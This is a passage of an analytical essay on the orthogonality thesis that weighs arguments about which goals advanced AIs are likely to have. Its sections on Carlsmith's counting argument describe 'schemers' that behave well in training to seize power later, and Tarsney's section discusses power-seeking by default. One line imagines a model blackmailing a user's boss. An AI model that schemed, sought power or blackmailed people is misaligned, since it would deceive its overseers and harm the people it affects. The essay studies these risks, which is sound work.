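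Taylor admits that arguments on both sides, including her own, lack mathematical rigour. She roughly guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, whereas orthogonality would make it 90, but she isn't sure what question this answers.

### Philosophical ability

In the comments on Armstrong's draft, Wei Dai suggested how intelligence might determine an agent's goal. Perhaps no mind can improve itself past a certain point without philosophical ability, something like the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to formalize. Perhaps the same ability also reliably leads a mind to decide that one particular goal is right. All agents past that point would then share that goal. Dai claimed only that we don't understand philosophy well enough to rule this out.

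Armstrong replied that we don't understand it well enough to call the idea likely either. He asked why anyone would find the idea plausible when the same claim about mathematical ability sounds absurd. Dai answered that humans can improve their theories of decision-making by philosophical reasoning and also tend to choose their goals that way, whereas animals and existing programs do neither. He suggested that a dislike of arbitrariness might explain this correlation, and that the ultimate philosopher might conclude that every goal is arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain.

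Another commenter objected that an agent that knows its goal has no reason to replace it with a less arbitrary one, since doing so would not help it achieve its current goal. Dai answered that humans may not have goals in this strong sense, and that an agent too rigid to reconsider its goal might also be too rigid to improve its decision theory.

The commenter thought such an agent could still improve, because it could foresee that a better decision theory would serve its goal. For example, if other agents will reward it when they predict that it will cooperate, it can rewrite itself beforehand so that it will. Dai replied that this is an inferior patch that wouldn't help in dealings with agents who lived before the rewrite.

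Armstrong's unlimited designer could do the philosophy itself and give the small agent the best decision theory along with goal G. The small agent then wouldn't need whatever habit of mind leads philosophers to question their goals, so Dai's suggestion holds only if capable agents have to keep solving new philosophical problems for themselves. Armstrong also observed that the philosophical progress he knew of was about how to make better decisions given a goal, not which goals to have. That is some evidence against Dai's suggestion, but Dai seems right that it isn't enough to support Armstrong's claim that convergence is "very unlikely".

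Another commenter proposed a weaker denial, that efficient agents with goal G are possible but unstable, and that any drift in their values soon leads them to the "right" goal. Armstrong's designer doesn't refute this, because the agent it produces might work well only until the first small error. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't refute it either, because the theorem covers only changes that the agent chooses. But the commenter gave no reason why drift should lead agents to one goal rather than to many different ones.

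### Results that would settle the matter

A proof of the strong form would need a bound that holds for a whole class of goals at once. Suppose we scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem might say that for every goal G in the class, every budget *b* and every hired agent that fits within *b*, some agent with G as its final goal satisfies

V(agent with goal G, budget 1.05 × *b*) ≥ V(hired agent, budget *b*) − ε.

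The factor 1.05 and the small number ε would have to be the same for every goal. If they could vary without limit, the theorem would show little more than that some large enough budget exists for each goal. AIXItl's guarantee is roughly similar in form and doesn't depend on what the reward is for, but it concerns provable estimates of reward, and achieving it multiplies computing time by about 2^*l*.

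A proof in the other direction would show that hired agents can pursue some tractable goal efficiently, while every agent that has it as a final goal needs, say, twice the resources. Such a result would refute the strong form. It would refute the weak form only if the extra resources needed were so great that no capable agent could have the goal. To support the inevitabilist, it would also have to apply to every goal except the favoured one.

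Experiments could shift opinion without settling the question. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* says its view would lose support if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets even as their understanding of the world changed in major ways.

Either proof would need to define what it means for a program to have a final goal. If any program that reliably makes paperclips counts as wanting them, an agent steadily paid to make them already qualifies, and the first theorem is trivial. If only a program with an explicit, permanent utility function counts, the theorem may not apply to humans or most of the machines people build.

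## From possible minds to likely minds

Even a proof that an efficient agent could exist for every tractable goal would not show which goals real machines are likely to have, because that depends on how people build them.

### Two ways of building a mind

Suppose there are 100 possible final goals, and engineers could build an equally capable agent with any of them. Five of the goals are safe for people and 95 are not. One laboratory's process picks a goal at random, so each has a probability of 1%. A second laboratory's process produces one particular goal 99% of the time, and the other 99 goals share the remaining 1%.

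The orthogonality thesis is true in both laboratories, because a capable agent is possible for each goal, but the chance of getting a safe agent differs greatly between them.

| Building process | Probability of a safe agent |
|---|---|
| Every goal is equally likely | 5% |
| One goal 99% of the time, and that goal is safe | 99.04% |
| One goal 99% of the time, and that goal is unsafe | 0.05% |

An existence proof can't help an outsider work out which process a laboratory uses, because it holds for both. Comparing the goals of two finished agents from the same laboratory would help a great deal, since they would match only 1% of the time in the first laboratory but about 98% of the time in the second.

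### Armstrong's Bayesian thesis

In his 2012 draft, Armstrong proposed a "Bayesian" version of the orthogonality thesis for the period before anyone knows how advanced AI will be built. Under this version, as far as anyone knows during that period, if people can build superintelligent AIs at all, they can build them with more or less any goal. He expected the thesis to narrow as researchers learned which methods work, what tasks AIs will do and what their designers want. On the eve of the first superintelligent AIs, it would have "pretty much collapsed". Any goal would still be possible in theory, but the AIs would likely have either the goals their designers wanted or goals that resulted from a few specific ways of getting them wrong.

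The second laboratory shows why ignorance can look like randomness. An outsider who knows that it favours one goal, but not which, might reasonably give each goal a probability of 1%, the same as for the first laboratory. But after seeing one agent from the second laboratory, the outsider can predict the next one's goal with some confidence, whereas seeing an agent from the first doesn't help predict later ones.

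Developers now build their most capable systems by training large neural networks, mostly on human text, so by Armstrong's account the Bayesian thesis should already have narrowed considerably.

Armstrong left this version out of the published paper. There he says that a specific team will build the first AIs with specific methods, which will probably aim at a narrow target in the space of goals. The thesis therefore matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. He also says that his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents people could build, but do not prove it.

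### The charge of equivocation

The essay that polled readers about the word "orthogonal" accuses people who worry about AI of switching between three claims. The first is that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is theoretically possible. The second is that there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will be unfriendly. The third is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, which makes a friendly AI extremely unlikely. The essay complains that when a sceptic questions one of the stronger claims, defenders respond by arguing for the first.

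Some wording in Armstrong's published paper makes it easy to confuse possible minds with likely ones. When he says that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's goals, he presumably means that few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a reader could take him to mean that all goals are about equally likely. He also opens with a list of scientists whose ethics varied widely, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and the amoral von Braun. The list is weak evidence about how often intelligence and good character go together, rather than about what is possible, because he picked the names himself and did not compare them with less intelligent people.

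Armstrong's main argument about superintelligent AI has a different limitation. He distinguishes two ways of denying the thesis for AIs that people could build. "Incompleteness" is the claim that large categories of goals are out of reach, and "convergence" is the claim that all such AIs would have one of a small set of goals. Against convergence, he points out that designers with immoral goals would use every method they knew to stop their AI from becoming moral. Convergence requires nearly all such designers to fail, even those who foresee the danger.

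That is a strong argument against the claim that *all* superintelligent AIs would end up with the same few goals. But convergence is also false in the second laboratory, which occasionally produces each of the other 99 goals, even though its next agent's goal is still very predictable. The essay similarly objects that goals could be strongly correlated with intelligence even if this kind of convergence is false.

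The charge of equivocation seems fair as a criticism of how people use the thesis. It is less fair to Bostrom and Armstrong, who both distinguish possibility from ease or likelihood, although Bostrom does so in a footnote. The essay's author doesn't think either of them meant to mislead.

### Who denies that such minds are possible

If the thesis is only about possibility, it may seem to have no opponents. A commenter on a related post asked whether any AI researcher believes that a designer with unlimited intelligence and computing power could not create AIs with diverse goals. The commenter found it more plausible that the only workable routes to superintelligence, such as artificial evolution or copying human brains, might severely limit the goals it can have, and that general-purpose planners might remain uncompetitive until a superintelligence already exists.

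Armstrong admits that someone who rejects objective morality may find the thesis too obvious to need defending. But he finds the opposite view surprisingly common. He cites Kornai's argument from Gewirth about other agents' rights, and M. R. Waser's view that any AI that starts with some mild constraints will tend towards certain moral systems.

An existence proof counts more strongly against some of these views than others. Kornai's view rules out a capable agent that ignores everyone's rights, so the exhaustive planner that maximizes paperclips is a counterexample. A follower of Gewirth would have to reply that the planner is not an agent in the relevant sense. Waser's view covers only AIs that start with the mild constraints, so an idealized agent without them doesn't refute it.

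Armstrong wrote in the draft that he was addressing philosophers rather than programmers. He would consider the paper a success if it made people who expect clever machines to be moral argue for that view instead of assuming it. The existence proofs suit this modest aim well.

### Coherence arguments

One argument for moving from possible minds to likely ones is that real machines will come to resemble the idealized agents. Someone who prefers coffee to water, tea to coffee, and water to tea might pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps, they would have the drink they started with and three pence less. On this view, developers work to make AIs competent, and competent agents don't lose money this way, so advanced AIs will have coherent preferences and act as if they maximize expected utility.

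Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, splits the argument into three premises and rejects all of them.

The first premise is that an agent exposes itself to a guaranteed loss if it breaks any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Nobody has shown this for continuity, the axiom about small changes in probability. An agent that breaks continuity might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, however small the risk. This looks odd, but the penny isn't a guaranteed loss because the agent gets a lower risk of disaster in return.

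The second premise is that advanced AIs will avoid exploitation. Bales points out that companies face fierce competition and still let their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. An agent with such preferences loses nothing unless someone knows about them and can offer the right trades. Coherence also gives no protection against fraud or threats, and the effort of making an AI's preferences coherent could instead go into teaching it about financial markets, which might protect its money better. An AI with circular preferences may not want a coherent successor, because the successor would lack one of its preferences and might use resources to bring about things the AI doesn't want.

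The last premise, that knowing an AI will maximize expected utility would help us predict what it will do, is false because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Even the person who pays for the three swaps can be coherent if they want coffee at one o'clock, tea at two and water at three. Bales concludes that the prediction that an AI will maximize expected utility is useful only if we already know something about which utility functions AIs are likely to have. We might learn this by studying current training methods, or by arguing that AIs will tend to have simple goals.

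His criticism still allows a weaker conclusion, that pressure for competence probably pushes AIs towards maximizing expected utility, especially in common situations where exploitation is a serious risk. This makes the idealized agents somewhat more relevant to real machines. But it does not show which goals are likely, since every agent from both laboratories could be a perfect expected utility maximizer.

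### Counting arguments

Counting arguments try to estimate how likely a kind of goal is from how many goals of that kind there are. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) applies this to "schemers", AIs that behave well during training in order to gain power later. Many goals could motivate an AI to scheme, provided they concern what happens after the "episode", the period over which training rewards its behaviour. An AI that gets high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the AIs that do well in training, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

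Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the argument, which he admits is not especially principled. He argues only that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we know why training would avoid it. *Scheming AIs* also contains an argument that relies more on how training works. Training changes a network in small steps. If goals that lead to scheming are common, one of them is probably close to whatever goal a partly trained model already has, and moving to it may be the easiest way to raise the model's reward.

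Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network that memorizes its training examples can give any answers to other questions, whereas a network that learns the underlying rule has to get those right too. The parody concludes that, because there are far more memorizers, we should expect training to produce one. In one experiment, a network learned from 992 addition problems out of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. Among all the functions that get the 992 problems right, the share that also get most of the others right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet networks trained this way do learn to solve new problems. Larger networks can represent even more functions that fail on new examples, but they usually generalize better.

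Bad networks are also possible. Belrose and Pope describe how Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced some by rewarding a network for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks scored nearly perfectly on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Some were very similar to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new data. Goldstein and colleagues therefore have an existence proof for bad networks, but ordinary training still avoids them.

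Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we describe the outcomes. *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The question has no single answer because it doesn't specify how to choose the chord. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius as its midpoint, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the whole disc.

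The 100 goals have the same problem. If we treat each goal as equally likely, the chance of a safe agent is 5%. But suppose the 95 unsafe goals are all about making as many of some object as possible, and the five safe ones are all about people's welfare. If we treat these two kinds of goal as equally likely, the chance is 50%.

A commenter on that essay defends counting with the example of AIXI. If we chose its utility function using random bits, with shorter functions more likely, we would almost certainly not get any given complex goal. The commenter thinks friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any measure, unless someone builds in a lot of specific information favouring them.

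The essay answers that utility functions have no uniquely correct encoding and that AIXI is only one way to think about intelligent neural networks. Its author suspects that very few of the possible sets of DNA for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. Nobody knows how hard it is to find a training process that is equally reliable at producing AIs that don't kill people.

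The commenter seems right that the information has to come from somewhere, but training on human text and feedback provides a huge amount of information about what people value. The commenter accepts that training could shift the odds enormously. The remaining dispute is over how much of this information ends up in an AI's goals and how much is merely knowledge it can use, which can't be settled by counting possible goals.

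The parody shows that counts are a poor guide to what training produces, but not that scheming is rare. A network that adds correctly on new problems is doing the same thing as in training, whereas a schemer would behave well in training and change its behaviour when it saw an opportunity. Belrose and Pope briefly give some reasons to think training works against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer would have to react dramatically to subtle signs that it could escape.

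Belrose and Pope also doubt that trained AIs contain a separate goal that could be counted. Carlsmith describes a common picture of an AI with a "goal-achieving engine" and a "goal slot" whose contents can be changed. AIXI with a replaceable utility function fits this picture exactly. Belrose and Pope expect trained networks to have many context-dependent habits, which people may or may not find useful to summarize as a goal.

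Even an explicit objective inside a system may not describe the system's goal. In one of Belrose and Pope's examples, a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for operations and a second program to pick the plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the model proposed an enormous number of plans, they would expect the winner to be something like cleaning the operating room forever without operating, rather than a plot to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that real AIs resemble the idealized agents. But Belrose and Pope leave open which habits will dominate in unfamiliar situations, where a schemer would be dangerous.

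### Selection by designers and training

Arguments about selection begin with the people and methods that produce AIs, so they are the right kind of argument for judging which AIs we are likely to build. Almost no developer wants to wipe out humanity, and developers can retrain or discard an AI that behaves badly. *Counting arguments in AI safety* argues that economic pressures and the culture inside AI companies will probably select against AIs with absurd goals.

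Armstrong notes that designers might fail to instil the goal they intended, or succeed and then realize that it wasn't what they wanted. He uses this possibility to argue against convergence. If accidents and faulty methods push AIs away from their intended goals, we might expect those AIs to end up with many different goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more pessimistic argument about training in their 2025 book. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, summarizes their central claim as saying that future AIs trained with methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones. The book supports this claim with an analogy to evolution. The critics object that the book offers no theory that data could refute. The existence proofs don't help either side, because both already accept that an AI with alien goals is possible.

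As language models become more capable, the utilities that researchers fit to them become more similar to one another. This suggests that current training is more like the second laboratory than the first, but it does not show whether the goals that training favours are safe.

### The evolutionary objection

Heylighen argues that intelligence and values arise together. Living things must constantly feed and repair themselves, and natural selection has given them internal mechanisms that reject bad actions before they prove fatal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. The taste is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that eating it would cause illness. In Heylighen's view, all evolved intelligence mixes knowledge and value in this way, because an animal needs values to determine which parts of the world deserve attention.

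Heylighen thinks machines need such a filter too, because no machine can examine every option. With 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10^88 possible games of chess. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2,000 possible answers of 500 words. Large language models avoid this problem by predicting which words would plausibly come next, and the human values in their training texts shape those predictions. If the prompt is "Killing innocent people is", the model will almost certainly continue with a condemnation. He expects that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible will never suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

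This part of the argument is about one method of building AI, so it concerns which goals are likely. If it is correct, training on human text favours goals close to human ones, which would be good news about the machines people are building.

Heylighen also claims it is impossible for a real machine to cope with so many options if it judges every step by a single utility function. The number of options doesn't establish this. Chess programs play superbly without examining 4 × 10^88 games because they estimate which positions are promising, and these estimates serve only the goal of winning. A paperclip maximizer could similarly learn to avoid fires and keep its suppliers happy because these habits usually lead to more paperclips. Heylighen answers that such shortcuts depend on a particular type of problem and don't easily carry over to an open-ended world. He may be right that a capable agent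 needs a rich set of values to guide its attention, but he doesn't show that these must be human values or that the agent must hold them for their own sake.

Heylighen's conclusion also allows for intelligent machines with dangerous values. If AIs could copy themselves with variations, selection would favour the copies that spread best, and he warns that AIs might evolve values that conflict with ours. He also does not think current models are perfectly safe. A model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, so developers still have to train models to avoid such methods.

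### The place of the proof in the argument for catastrophic risk

The existence proof shows that a machine's high intelligence does not imply that it is benevolent. The proof does not support the conclusion that the machine is hostile, and it does not give a probability of harm.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney sets out the other premises that an argument for catastrophic risk needs. The first is that power is useful for a very wide range of final goals, so agents tend to seek it by default. The second is that developers can't be very confident, before they release an AI, that they have trained this tendency out of it. The orthogonality thesis supports the second premise because it implies that intelligence alone won't remove the tendency. But the premise also depends on it being difficult to give an AI the right goals, or at least to check that it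 has them. The last premise is that a superhuman AI that seeks power would be catastrophic for people.

Tarsney examines only the first of these claims. He imagines an agent with a randomly generated utility function. The random process must treat all outcomes alike, exclude no range of utility functions, and have zero probability of producing an agent indifferent to everything. This represents our ignorance of an agent's goals, much as Armstrong's Bayesian thesis does. Neither laboratory's process has to work this way. Tarsney proves that if one option lets the agent achieve everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first.

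Few real choices are so simple, and we can't always derive a prediction from ignorance. In an example based on one of Tarsney's proofs, an agent chooses between two options, with four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

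| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one outcome 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Gives one outcome 1 and the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the one outcome it dislikes, while one that is hard to please wants the power to promote the one outcome it likes. To predict which option a random agent will choose, we need to know which type is more common, and that depends on how agents get their goals.

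The prediction is more reliable for an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to want such power. If advanced AIs instead live among many strong rivals, so that seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices, Tarsney thinks his results may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

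He also stresses that he has given no reason to think the goals of real AIs will be anything like randomly generated. These AIs may predictably have values that make them uninterested in power, or values close enough to ours that their power would do no harm. The existence proofs don't provide such a reason either, because they don't show how goals are distributed.

Two people can be certain of the orthogonality thesis and still disagree widely about the danger. Suppose one of them thinks there is a 10% chance that developers will fail to give an advanced AI the right goals, a 50% chance that it will then seek power, and a 50% chance that this will end in catastrophe. The overall risk is 2.5%. If the other puts these figures at 80%, 90% and 90%, the risk is about 65%. Proving the thesis would not change either estimate, but it should raise the estimate of someone who thought failure was unlikely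 only because they expected any sufficiently intelligent machine to be kind.
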